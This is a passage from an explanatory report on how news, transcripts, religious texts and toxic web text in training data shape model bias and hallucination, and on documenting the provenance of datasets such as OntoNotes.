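The subtitle credit is the strongest evidence of what Whisper learned from. People do say "thanks for watching", but hardly anyone says a subtitle credit aloud, so a model is unlikely to have learned it from accurate transcripts of speech. The credit appears in other languages too. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in 4 of 16 transcribed conversations, and one of these ended with the German for "Subtitles by". Whisper therefore almost certainly learned from some captions.

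*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) suggests that this could happen because nobody checked Whisper's training data by hand, so silence or music may have been paired with unrelated text. If a video's closing music often came with a caption thanking viewers, the model would learn to produce that caption for similar audio. It would be copying frequencies from its training data, as described earlier for pronouns.

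None of these studies ran the direct test, which would be to retrain Whisper without captions. The captions explain only some of the invented text. Koenecke and colleagues found language that falsely suggests authority in about 25 of the 312 transcripts they examined, while violent passages were more common and have no known source. The true share of stock phrases may be higher, because the study missed any invention that was identical in both runs.

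Recent experiments show that training examples affect how often Whisper invents text. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports on 66 fine-tuned versions of Whisper, trained in 33 pairs. One model in each pair also learned from recordings of a synthetic voice saying the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. These extra recordings reduced invented text on real audio without speech in 31 of the 33 pairs. The best model produced words on 1 of 42 silent clips, compared with 26 for the original Whisper, but it still produced words on 48% of the real recordings without speech. The experiments do not show which of Whisper's original training examples caused the problem.

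Training data may not be the only cause, since *Calm-Whisper* (2025) also lists model design and unclear audio. Whisper has a component that predicts the next word much as a language model does. When the audio contains little information, that component's output depends mostly on what usually came next in training.

Developers have trained other models on Whisper's transcripts. Zolkepli argues that these models inherit Whisper's tendency to invent text even if their developers first remove the invented passages, because the training data then contains no examples of silence correctly left blank. That is plausible, but Zolkepli did not test any of the models he names. *Calm-Whisper* notes that the developers of one of them, Distil-Whisper, found it less prone than Whisper to inventing text on long recordings.

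Models can also pick up a harmless style from captions. Professional subtitlers shorten what people say and sometimes change the tense. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) found that a model trained on such subtitles lost points on tests that required every word. This is a fault only if the user wants an exact record rather than a readable summary.

#### Privacy

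A recorded conversation can also expose the people in it, or people they talk about. The Whisper studies show a related problem, in which the model makes up personal details. In one clip, the speaker mentioned two people, whose names the researchers have withheld, and Whisper added a "Dorothy Maxwell". This name is unlikely to have leaked from AphasiaBank's recordings, which are restricted to research and so were probably not in Whisper's training data. Koenecke and colleagues worry that such inventions could end up in medical notes or court records.

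The closest evidence on real leaks comes from fine-tuning experiments by Borkar and colleagues, in which a model memorised far more of a collection of company emails than of ordinary web text. Telephone transcripts are also private and full of names, but they contain fewer of the templates and repeated passages that made the emails easy to memorise. I therefore expect models to memorise a smaller share of the OntoNotes calls than of the emails, but even one leaked passage could reveal a person's illness or divorce.

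News has this problem too. Silcock and colleagues state that their wire articles contain no private information because all were of regional or national importance. But the topics they label include crime reports and death notices, and the people in them may well have preferred to stay out of the papers.

### Religious texts

In July 2018, the news site Motherboard reported that Google Translate was turning nonsense into religious prophecy. When the source language was set to Maori, typing "dog" many times produced an English passage about the end times and the return of Jesus. Researchers suggested, based on the output, that Google had trained the system on Bible translations because some languages have little other translated text. They had not examined Google's training data. If they were right, the passage would be an example of source style, similar to what Whisper produces from silence.

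In *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages*, Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues (2023) at Meta later trained a speech recogniser on readings of the New Testament in 1,107 languages. This was a proper test of whether religious training text makes a model's output religious.

The team compared this recogniser with models trained on FLEURS, a collection of recordings in which people read sentences from Wikipedia. Both transcribed the same FLEURS recordings, in 51 languages. To decide which words to count, the researchers compared each word's frequency in the New Testament text with its frequency in Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. A word counted as potentially biased if

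$$\frac{\text{frequency in the New Testament text}}{\text{frequency in Common Crawl}} \ge 2$$

The share of such words was on average 0.7 percentage points higher in the Bible-trained model's output than in that of the FLEURS-trained models. Pratap and colleagues call this a slight bias.

Even that figure may overstate the religious content, because the word list was crude. The English list included "you", "that" and "they", and a Mongolian speaker said that most of the Mongolian words were ordinary vocabulary. In Persian, only two of the listed words were religious, "Jesus" and a word for spirit or ghost. The Bible-trained model wrongly produced these four times, and the FLEURS-trained model never did. In English, the two models produced "Jesus" equally often, and neither produced "Christ" or "lord".

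The team also checked whether the mostly male readers in the New Testament recordings had made the recogniser worse for women. In the 27 languages with enough recordings of both sexes, average error rates for men and women were very similar. Men had the higher rate in 14 languages and women in 13.

These results are reassuring about ordinary speech, but they don't contradict the Google Translate reports. The recogniser always had a real sentence to transcribe, and the audio largely determined its output. Google Translate produced its prophecies from meaningless input, and Whisper's stock phrases came mostly from audio with no speech. To test for the same failure, Pratap and colleagues would have had to give their recogniser silence or noise and count how often the output resembled scripture.

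#### Respect, history and the shortage of other text

Hutchinson (2024) argues in *Modeling the Sacred* that even if a model's output were unbiased, it would still be an open question whether researchers should use sacred texts.

The first concerns respect. Text that researchers treat as data may be sacred to people who speak its language. Some Muslims regard any translation of the Quran as problematic, but none of the papers Hutchinson surveyed that use Quran translations to evaluate translation software discuss this. He also found that language researchers describing the Bible mostly mentioned its size, convenience and availability in many languages.

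His second point is that many Bible translations exist because missionaries wanted to convert people, often in places under colonial rule. Hutchinson cites the Kenyan legal scholar Makau Mutua, who calls the meeting of these missions with Indigenous cultures cultural genocide. Hutchinson thinks this description is valid in some cases but perhaps too strong in others, since some communities adapted Christianity to their own traditions or used Bible translations to keep their languages alive. About half of the 88 papers he examined that mention the Bible concern Indigenous languages.

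The third is provenance, which covers who made a translation, whether they were paid fairly and whether they agreed to its use. Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, trained translation models on texts from the Jehovah's Witnesses website until lawyers advised in 2023 that this breached copyright. Masakhane asked for permission, and the Jehovah's Witnesses refused.

The case for using the Bible is that many languages have little other data. It exists in over 2,000 languages, and translators translate it carefully. Pratap and colleagues note that speech technology covered only about 100 of the world's more than 7,000 languages before their work. On 54 languages, their recogniser made fewer than half as many word errors as Whisper. Speakers of languages that earlier systems left out may have no alternative to a model trained on scripture.

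They also consulted Christian ethicists, who concluded that most Christians would not consider the New Testament too sacred for machine learning. Their conclusion answers the concern about respect for Christians, but the historical objection is about the communities that missionaries tried to convert, and Christian ethicists can't speak for them. Hutchinson also finds that the test of religious bias lacks detail and regrets that the team had native speakers for so few languages.

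These arguments apply differently to OntoNotes. Its compilers wanted a text they could align with other languages, and they could not cite scarcity as a reason because English has plenty of other text. The colonial objection hardly applies to a simple English paraphrase made for deaf readers, but it becomes relevant when researchers transfer the annotations to other translations, as Gessler did for 859 languages.

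### Which findings carry over to OntoNotes?

| Source | Measured in other models | Inferred | Apparently untested for OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Gender stereotypes in word vectors; small political shifts and uneven detection of hate speech | Old newswire would pass on its errors and prejudices | Whether Journal or Xinhua text changes how a system treats any group |
| Transcripts | Invented text, more often for people with aphasia | Video captions supplied the stock phrases | Whether a generative model trained on the calls would reveal private details |
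| Religious texts | A slight excess of words common in the New Testament | Bible translations caused the prophecies in Google Translate | Whether links learned from the New Testament cause errors in other text |

The findings on news matter most for a coreference resolver because they concern learned associations and unequal accuracy. But the word vectors suggest that general web text carries much the same gender stereotypes as news, so a skewed resolver would not show that the Journal caused the skew.

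The Whisper findings hardly apply to the resolver, because it receives text rather than sound and cannot add a sentence. They would matter more if someone used OntoNotes to fine-tune a model that generates text. Tests would then need to include empty, garbled or very short inputs, since ordinary sentences might not reveal the captions, prayers and private remarks in the model's training text.

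## What happens to a model when its training text is changed?

Yahia and colleagues found that models' stereotypes matched the word counts in their training text, but this does not prove that the counted passages caused the stereotypes. A common stereotype also appears in jokes and stories that never use the counted words, and a model could have learned it from those. Comparing models trained on different corpora doesn't isolate the cause either, because the corpora will also differ in topic, vocabulary and much else.

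A stronger test is to change one property of the text and train again, keeping everything else the same, including the order of the documents. Researchers then have to compare the result with the ordinary variation between runs. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) got different results even when they repeated the same stretch of training on the same data from the same starting point. They attribute this to how the work was spread across processors. They also point out that a positive result shows only that the property is a cause, meaning that changing it measurably changes the behaviour. The behaviour may have other causes and may not go away.

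### Swapping pronouns

Biderman and colleagues built the Pythia models for experiments of this kind. They trained all the models on public text in the same order and saved 154 snapshots of each. To test the effect of pronouns, they went back to a snapshot 21 billion tokens before the end and repeated the last 7% of training with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. They did this for models of 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For the 1.4-billion model, they also tried changing the pronouns in the last 21% of training.

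They then gave each model a WinoBias sentence and asked which of two pronouns could replace a job title, for example "him" or "her" for "the librarian". A score of 1 means the model always preferred the stereotyped pronoun, and 0.5 means no bias. The score fell for every model size, and the largest model went from favouring the stereotyped pronoun to favouring the other one.

The second test, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often a model assigns the higher probability to the more stereotyped of two similar sentences. Bias on this test also fell at every model size. The drop was clearest in the larger models, which had started out more biased. The swap hardly changed scores on a general test of language ability.

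The WinoBias score may overstate how much the models' associations between jobs and gender changed. A model that had learned to answer "her" every time would match the stereotype for librarians but not for mechanics. If the test has equal numbers of stereotypically female and male jobs, that model would score 0.5 and look unbiased. This cannot explain why the largest model scored below 0.5, but it could explain some of the fall in the others. The experiment also replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones instead of balancing the two, so it shows that pronouns in the training text affect the score, but not what effect a balanced mixture would have.

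Nadkarni and colleagues made a narrower change to the training text of OLMo 2, another family of models with public training data, using the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions. They first picked WinoBias pairs on which a model was biased, meaning it got the stereotyped version right and the other version wrong. Then they searched a stretch of the training text for documents that mention the jobs in those pairs, and swapped only the pronouns that fit the stereotype. They repeated that stretch of training three times.

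| Model | Stereotyped gender of the jobs | Documents changed | Tokens changed | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | male | 12.1% | 0.6% | 82 |
| 1B | female | 7.1% | 0.7% | 91 |
| 7B | male | 7.7% | 0.4% | 29 |
| 7B | female | 4.5% | 0.4% | 18 |

The accuracy gap between the two versions narrowed in all four cases, and it narrowed more in the 1-billion-parameter model, which had more bias to begin with. Changing fewer than one in a hundred tokens therefore reduced the bias. Some bias remained, and Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that the matching documents were not its only cause. One likely reason is that they edited the data for only a short stretch of training, 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger, and left all the earlier data unchanged. They also counted a document as a match if the job and the pronoun both appeared anywhere in it, so many of the swapped pronouns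 must have referred to somebody else.

Their experiments on facts show more clearly how much a model can still learn after a targeted edit. A model learns that Paris is the capital of France at some point in training, and the most likely sources are documents from just before that point that mention both. Replacing those documents, which made up 0.5% to 4.7% of that stretch of training text, lowered accuracy on the facts in question, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always giving the most common answer. Stopping the learning completely required replacing every document that mentioned either the subject or the answer, which was 17% to 44% of the text. A small edit leaves the model many other ways to learn the fact, and an edit large enough to remove them changes so much text that it is hard to tell which part mattered.

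Both pronoun experiments used text-generating models. The nearest equivalent for coreference systems is still the experiment in which Zhao and colleagues retrained them on OntoNotes plus a gender-swapped copy of it.

### Finding the responsible documents

Swapping pronouns tests for a bias that researchers already suspect. Another approach is to find the documents that contributed most to a bias, whatever they contain. In principle, a researcher could remove one document, retrain the model, measure the bias, put the document back and repeat this for every other document, but a million documents would require a million training runs.

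*Influence functions* estimate the result without the retraining. If θ stands for the trained model's weights and *n* for the number of training examples, then the weights without example *k* are approximately

$$\theta_{-k} \approx \theta + \frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_k,\theta)$$

∇L is the direction in which the loss on example *k* rises fastest. Training on the example pushed the weights the opposite way, so removing it moves them in this direction. H describes how sharply the total loss rises when the weights move. In directions where it rises sharply, the other examples keep the weights close to their current values, so removing one example changes little.

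Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, adapted this to GloVe, a method that computes word vectors from counts of which words occur near each other. To remove a document, they subtracted its counts from the total, then estimated new vectors for the few words that the bias measure uses. The document's contribution is the bias before removal minus the estimated bias after.

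They tried this on *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007 and on Simple English Wikipedia. One measure was whether science words are closer to male words and arts words to female ones. The newspaper vectors scored 1.14, where 0 would mean no difference.

The team checked the estimates by removing sets of documents and retraining several times. Predicted and actual changes agreed closely, with an *r*² of at least 0.985 (1 would be perfect). Removing sets chosen by the method changed the bias significantly in 38 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 36 for randomly chosen sets. Removing the 1,000 articles that contributed most to the bias, 0.07% of the newspaper, reversed it. The same lists also worked on word2vec, a different kind of word vector, where removing 10,000 articles lowered the bias score from 1.35 to 0.11.

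Most of the articles that increased the bias were respectable. They included obituaries of male scientists, such as a 93-year-old astronomer at the US Naval Observatory, and a list of 60 new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all men. One of the articles that most reduced the bias was about the glass ceiling for women in astronomy. These articles are from the *Times*, but the *Wall Street Journal* part of OntoNotes is similar in kind and partly overlaps with them in time. Somebody reading it for "undesirable content" would probably pass over articles like these, so there is good reason to think that a search for offensive passages would miss much of what teaches a model stereotypes.

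Simple counting also misses some of the influential articles, a few of which contained only synonyms of the science or arts words in the test. On Wikipedia, removing the ten documents that a count-based method ranked highest reduced the bias by 4%, while removing the ten that Brunet and colleagues identified reduced it by 40%.

The ease with which 1,000 articles reversed the score is also a reason to distrust it. Many of the most influential documents were about astronomy or contained the word "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their groups. Rare words appear in few examples, so their vectors change easily, and the score averages over a small number of words. Removing the right articles about astronomy could therefore correct the average while leaving most other associations unchanged. However, a second measure of gender bias also moved in the expected direction.

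Text that lowers a bias score isn't always neutral either. *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations* (2020) used a related method on word vectors and found that many of the examples most helpful for lowering the score were slanted the other way, such as ones linking men with art. Adding more of them would lower the score by teaching the model a second stereotype.

#### Tracing larger models

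Word vectors are a simple case for tracing the influence of training text. For the Grenander system, a tracing method would need to follow that influence through both pretraining and fine-tuning. *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (2021) mentions tools that do this, as well as faster ones for large models. The calculation needs further approximations for the pretraining of a large language model.

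Those approximations may reduce accuracy. Nadkarni and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison by Akyürek and colleagues in which influence methods sometimes did no better than BM25, a standard keyword search, at finding the documents behind a fact. They also cite 2025 work by Chang and colleagues in which documents with high estimated influence did not always state the fact in question. Such documents may still have influenced the model. The *New York Times* articles affected the vectors even though they contained no science words, and only retraining could show that.

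Nadkarni and colleagues used retraining to compare two search methods. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had just learned to answer and replaced the 1,000 documents that best matched each question. Accuracy fell by 13 to 42 points when the documents were chosen with BM25, depending on the model and the question set, and by 4 to 30 points when they were chosen with a neural search program. The drop was smaller with the neural program in all six comparisons. Accuracy stayed well above the baseline with both methods. They also had GPT-5 classify a sample of the matches, and it rated between 10% and 61% as containing enough information to answer the question.

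A list of documents that resemble an output is therefore only a list of possible causes. It will miss text that acts indirectly and include text that had no effect. An influence estimate can pick up indirect effects, but it is reliable mainly when little text is removed, and it explains only the behaviour chosen for measurement. Even for GloVe, the estimates underestimated the true change when enough text was removed to reverse the bias.

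### Leaving text out

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of text, the largest experiment of this kind at the time. For one set of models, they removed toxic documents from C4, a large collection of web pages. They identified these documents with Perspective, a commercial program that scores text from 0 to 1 by how likely readers are to find it toxic, meaning obscene, insulting, threatening or hateful towards a group. The table gives changes relative to a model trained on all of C4.

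| What they removed | Share of text removed | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.9 | 5% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 14% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 24% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 39% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic documents | 8% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

Filtering made the models produce less toxic text, and heavier filtering had a larger effect. It also made them somewhat worse at recognising toxic text, which matters for a model meant to moderate a forum. The models also got worse at question answering, perhaps partly because they had less text to learn from.

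They also trained models on the Pile, a collection of text from many sources, leaving out one group of sources at a time. Removing the books, 7% of the text, lowered toxic output by 6.2%, and removing a collection of web pages recommended on Reddit, also 7%, lowered it by 5.2%. The books contained the most profanity and sex, although books have a reputation as high-quality text. Removing Wikipedia, 2% of the text, raised toxic output by 4.2%. Chat logs, emails and subtitles, the group closest to the telephone calls in OntoNotes, made up only 1% of the text, and removing them changed toxic output by 0.4%.

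These smaller differences are hard to interpret, because Longpre and colleagues could not afford to repeat their training runs. Their measurements can vary even for the same model. On one of the three tests that make up the score for toxic output, they report 3.9% for the unfiltered C4 model in one place and 3.4% in another. That difference would shift the combined score by more than 4%, about as much as removing Wikipedia did, but it is far too small to explain a fall of 52%.

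#### Whose text do filters remove?

The original version of C4 used a cruder filter, which dropped every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words. The list was first drawn up to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions, and it includes "sex" as well as slurs and "porn". In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge and colleagues examined what the filter removed, and in particular whether it was more likely to remove pages that mention minorities or use dialects other than white American English. Longpre and colleagues summarise the outcome as a shortage of text in the filtered corpus from American minority communities and from countries such as India and Nigeria. Dodge and colleagues recommended against this kind of filtering.

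A filter based on a word list can easily remove health advice for gay men and miss hateful pages that use none of the listed words. That may be why Luccioni and Viviano, who also studied C4 in 2021, recommended the opposite. They found a good deal of hate speech and sexually explicit text left after filtering and called for stronger filters.

Longpre and colleagues also tested the word list. It removed 21% of C4 and lowered toxic output by 25.6%. The Perspective filter lowered it by nearly as much, 23.8%, while removing 14% of the corpus. So about a third of what the list removed made little difference to toxic output. Perspective also labels some neutral text as toxic, so switching to it would reduce the problem but not end it.

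Quality filters can have a similar bias. Longpre and colleagues cite research by Gururangan and colleagues on GPT-3's filter, which favoured writing from wealthier postal districts and did not track whether a text was factual or had won literary acclaim. *AboutMe* (2024) offers a way to check other filters by grouping websites according to how their owners describe themselves on their "about" pages, then comparing whose pages a filter would keep or remove.

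Systems already make more errors on African American English and on names that are rare in their training text. Removing more of that text to make a model less offensive would probably increase these errors, and the people affected would include some of those the removal was meant to protect.

### Adding the worst text on purpose

Most companies correct their models after pretraining, so the corrected model's behaviour is what matters to users. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether toxic text in pretraining makes the correction harder. They trained OLMo models with 1 billion parameters on C4 and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, training each version twice.

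They then tried several corrections. They added a sentence to the prompt asking for respectful output. They also tried *steering*, which finds the direction in the model's internal numbers that separates toxic from harmless text, then pushes the numbers away from the toxic side while the model writes. The other corrections were fine-tuning on good examples and *preference training*, in which a model learns from pairs of answers that people or programs have ranked. The table gives the toxicity of the output, on a scale from 0 to 100, for two sets of prompts, Toxigen (T) and RealToxicityPrompts (R).

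| Correction | Clean, T | Clean, R | 10% 4chan, T | 10% 4chan, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 49.5 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 29.1 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.6 | 7.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 37.6 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 27.5 | 13.0 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the model trained without it. After any of the corrections, it was less toxic. The benefit peaked when 4chan text made up around 10% to 15% of the training data and then shrank.

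Li and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. In a very small model trained on artificial sequences, the directions for rarer patterns overlapped more with others. If a language model was trained on little toxic text, pushing it away from toxicity will also push it away from unrelated things. In line with this, a simple classifier was about one percentage point better, on average, at detecting toxicity from a model's internal numbers when the model had been trained with 4chan text.

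Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's ordinary language more than the clean model's. Both models had a loss close to 2.6 on web text before steering, and it rose to 3.23 for the 4chan model and 2.88 for the clean model. A fairer comparison is between settings that do similar damage. With weak steering, the 4chan model scored 16.3 and 20.1 on the two sets of prompts, at a loss of 2.65. With medium steering, the clean model scored 28.3 and 20.4, at a loss of 2.72. The 4chan model still did better, by a wide margin on the first set and hardly at all on the second.

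The team also attacked the models with prompts designed to break their safeguards. With strong steering, 38.5% of attacks succeeded on the 4chan model, compared with 46% on the clean one. The 4chan model had 15 fewer successful attacks out of 200 per model, a difference that could be due to chance.

This experiment is a good argument against filtering every toxic document out of a model's training data, but only if the model will be corrected later. Without correction, the 4chan text made models better at recognising toxicity but also made their output more toxic. The cleaner output lasts only as long as the correction. Li and colleagues cite evidence that preference training bypasses toxic behaviour without erasing it, and that later fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training even when nobody intends it. A developer who fine-tunes a corrected model on a new corpus could therefore end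 up with a more toxic model than one trained without the 4chan text.

### Do small-model results carry over?

None of these experiments changed the training text of a model with more than about 7 billion parameters. Today's leading models are much larger and go through far more training after pretraining, so the results may not apply to them.

The limited evidence suggests that changes to the training text affect larger models more. In the Pythia experiment, the effect of swapping pronouns grew with model size. Longpre and colleagues trained models on web text from different years and found that each year of mismatch between the pretraining text and the test lowered the score of their 1.5-billion-parameter model by 0.41 points on average, even after fine-tuning on text from the right period. A model with 20 million parameters lost 0.08 points. Biderman and colleagues found the link between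 common names and better trivia scores only in models of 2.8 billion parameters or more, and only after almost half of the training.

The OLMo 2 results do not fit this pattern, because the smaller model's bias changed more. But the smaller model also started with more bias and had a larger share of its documents edited, and the team edited the two models' text at different points in training. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of model size.

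A small model that shows no effect is poor evidence that a large one would show none. A specific proportion of toxic text, such as 10%, is even less likely to carry over from one model to another, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find their own. Model size is less of a concern for the Grenander system, because XLNet has at most a few hundred million parameters. That is within the range these experiments cover, although XLNet is a different type of model from those tested.

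### Choosing a remedy for a corpus like OntoNotes

Swapping has the best evidence behind it for gender. It does not require finding the harmful documents, and it caused little loss of accuracy in the experiments. Adding a swapped copy, as Zhao and colleagues did, seems safer than replacing one gender with the other, which gave the largest Pythia model a bias in the opposite direction. But swapping needs words that can change places without making the text nonsensical or false, as "he" and "she" usually can. Swapping "Muslim" and "Christian" in a news report or a New Testament passage would make the text false. Swapping also cannot add names or dialects that the corpus lacks.

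When a corpus lacks certain names and dialects, the remedy is to rebalance it with new text, as Shan and colleagues did with their worldwide news articles. But somebody has to label the new text by hand.

Filtering seems the weakest option for OntoNotes. A toxicity filter would flag little in the *Wall Street Journal*, and it would pass the articles from which a model learns that scientists are men. OntoNotes is also small, and dropping the New Testament would remove up to 15% of a coreference system's labelled text, including many of its examples of long chains of pronouns.

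Correction after training suits models that write text and follow instructions. A coreference resolver does neither, so prompting cannot correct it, and it does not produce toxic text. Its developers could in principle steer it or train it further on balanced sentences, but they would first need a test that detects the bias.

All changes to OntoNotes are limited because they leave XLNet's pretraining text unchanged. According to Longpre and colleagues, that text was 89% web pages, 8% Wikipedia and 3% books, and its makers filtered it for quality but apparently not for toxicity.

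Because the corpus is so small, testing what each of the three sources in the 2022 warning contributes would take fairly little computing. A team could retrain the Grenander system without the *Journal* articles, then without the telephone calls, then without the New Testament, and run WinoBias and a test of names on each version. It would also need versions trained with the same amount of text removed at random, as Brunet and colleagues had, because a smaller corpus could make the system worse for everyone.

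## What does a record of a dataset's origin reveal, and what does it leave out?

Retraining the Grenander system without the telephone calls would be simple only because OntoNotes labels every document by genre. Those labels are part of the corpus's *provenance*, the record of where its texts came from, who produced them, how the compilers chose and changed them, and what the licence allows.

A hospital might want to use an OntoNotes-trained tool to find names in transcripts of patients' calls. Its staff could learn from the dataset's provenance that telephone calls make up only 7% of the English text, that most of the callers were chatting with friends or relatives, and that the calls date from the 1990s. They would have good reason to distrust the tool's published score, which was measured mostly on news, and to test the tool on their own calls. They might also look for another tool.

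Provenance can also help to trace a fault. Bender and Friedman's *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* describes a program that rated reviews of Mexican restaurants as more negative than reviews of other restaurants with similar star ratings. Speer, who reported this in 2017, found that the program's word vectors linked "Mexican" with negative words. Knowing that the vectors came from general web text, where such links are common, helped to explain the fault.

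Complying with licences and getting consent also depend on records of a dataset's origin. Masakhane could ask the Jehovah's Witnesses for permission only because it knew whose translations it had used.

In *Towards Standards for Data Transparency for AI Models* (2024), the proceedings of a US advisory committee, one speaker, Dr. Jernite, argues more generally that tests of models are not yet good enough to guarantee trustworthy results, so anyone deciding whether to use a model also needs to know about its data.

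### The questions in a data statement

In 2018, Bender and Friedman proposed that every language dataset should come with a *data statement* that answers a fixed list of questions. The compilers would explain why they chose the texts and identify the language and its regional or social variety. They would give the number of speakers or writers and their ages, genders, ethnicities, native languages and social classes, along with similar details about the annotators and their training. They would also record when and where people produced the language, whether they were speaking spontaneously, whom they were addressing, and the genre and topics. A dataset built from older ones should include their data statements as an appendix. Papers that only use a dataset would carry a summary of 60 to 100 words.

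One of their worked examples, a set of about 19,000 tweets labelled for hate speech, shows why the first question matters. The compilers had searched for contentious terms, including the initials of the Australian television show *My Kitchen Rules*, and about 23% of the tweets were reactions to that show. Someone who knew only that the tweets contained sexist and racist abuse might expect a program trained on them to work equally well on abuse in a workplace or a football forum.

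Bender and Friedman wanted data statements to prevent what they call *emergent bias*, which arises when people use a system in a setting it was not designed for. They imagine an American hospital's disease-warning program failing in Nigeria. One of its components was trained only on edited US and British English, so it discards most local tweets as "not English". A real language identifier, described earlier, rejected African American tweets more often than white ones.

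They also cite the study of British customer reviews as evidence that language tools work better for people who resemble those in the training data. But the performance gap between age groups for English in that study was tiny, so a demographic mismatch is a reason to test a tool, not proof of a large error.

Bender and Friedman did not measure whether data statements reduce bias, and they argue that the effects can only emerge as people use the statements in practice. They also worry that strictly requiring data statements could shut out researchers from under-represented regions, or encourage people to reuse old datasets whose statements they can copy.

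Around the same time, Gebru and colleagues proposed *datasheets*, which serve a similar purpose for data of any kind. Their questions include who paid for the dataset, whether it identifies groups of people by age or gender, whether those people consented, what it should not be used for, and who will maintain it. The Virginia General Assembly's *AI Training Data Brief* describes data statements, which cover language data, as a close relative of datasheets.

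### Putting the questions to OntoNotes

The table applies the data-statement questions to the release document, the catalogue entry and the readme file from the Linguistic Data Consortium. It omits recording quality because OntoNotes distributes text, not sound.

| Question | Status | What the official documents give |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for choosing the texts | Partly answered | A wish for varied genres, and selection rules for some of them; no reason for the particular talk shows, websites or Bible translation |
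| Language variety | Partly answered | The three languages, and how much of the web and talk-show text is translated; no regional or social varieties |
| Speakers and writers | Partly answered | Gender and native-speaker status for talk shows; nothing similar for journalists, web authors or callers |
| Annotators | Unanswered | The institutions and supervisors, but not the annotators' ages, genders, ethnicities or native languages |
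| Speech situation | Partly answered | Whether people were writing, broadcasting or talking privately; few dates or places for the English text |
| Text characteristics: genre | Answered | A word count for each genre |
| Text characteristics: topic | Unanswered | Only the rule against purely financial stories |
| Source datasets | Partly answered | Names such as Penn Treebank and CallHome, without descriptions of the people in them |

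Weischedel and colleagues describe the labels in far more detail than the people involved. For example, they mark the files that only one annotator checked for coreference. Bender and Friedman observed the same imbalance across their field. OntoNotes was finished before they proposed their list of what to record about a dataset.

The missing information about annotators probably matters less for OntoNotes than it would for a hate speech dataset. People from different backgrounds may disagree about whether a tweet is sexist, but they rarely disagree about whether "their" refers to "auto workers". The missing information about speakers and writers is more serious, because without it readers can't tell whose names and ways of speaking the corpus lacks.

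Users can fill some of these gaps. The CallHome documents give callers' ages and education, and Garimella and colleagues worked out the gender of 379 *Journal* authors. Anyone with a licence can also read the whole corpus, which is how Zhao and colleagues could count men and women in it. Someone could therefore write a short data statement for the English part today:

OntoNotes contains about 1.7 million words of English, drawn from *Wall Street Journal* articles published around 1989, other news, talk shows, web posts, telephone calls from the 1990s, and a simplified modern Bible translation. Probably more than half of this text is translated. Over 80% of the people referred to with gendered pronouns are male. The callers are native speakers of American English, but little is known about the age, ethnicity or class of most other speakers and writers, or about the annotators.

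This would take up little space in a paper, and a reader would learn more from it than from the three source names in the 2022 warning.

### From a telephone call to a finished product

Information about a text tends to disappear as the text passes from one organisation to the next. The two people on a CallHome call knew each other and the people they gossiped about. The Linguistic Data Consortium kept the recording, a transcript of part of it, and some facts about the caller. The OntoNotes compilers added labels to the transcript, but a user who wants to know a caller's age has to go back to CallHome.

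Software that loads a dataset can remove more of the information about its origin. AllenNLP, a library for building language programs, includes a reader for OntoNotes that supplies each sentence with its labels. The reader names the speaker only where that information is available, mostly in talk shows and weblogs, and gives a dash otherwise.

The next step is a trained tool such as spaCy. In the licence file for spaCy's small Chinese model, Explosion, which develops spaCy, lists 13 authors for OntoNotes, a link and the words "commercial (licensed by Explosion)". These authors are the researchers who built the corpus, not the people who wrote or spoke the text. The entry omits the genres, the dates and the fact that some of the text came from private phone calls.

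A reader can recover much of this by following the link to the catalogue entry, where Weischedel and colleagues list the types of source, and from there to the release document. But each step depends on someone deciding to look. If a recruitment company used a spaCy model to pick out names in job applications, it might credit only spaCy. An applicant whose name the model missed would have no obvious way to find out that the model had learned names mainly from old news.

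The Grenander system has a second chain of this kind, through XLNet. XLNet was pretrained mostly on web pages, so no one could compile an equivalent list of writers.

#### Missing and wrong licences

OntoNotes is easier to trace than most datasets because it has one publisher, a permanent catalogue number and a known licence. MIT Sloan describes the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace datasets to their origins and offer a tool that summarises a dataset's creators, sources, licences and permitted uses.

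In 2023, the initiative published an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them, and the error rate in the licences was above 50%. A larger audit in 2024 covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried restrictions on commercial use. A developer who checks only the licence on the final package could therefore easily break the terms of the texts inside it.

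### What the law requires

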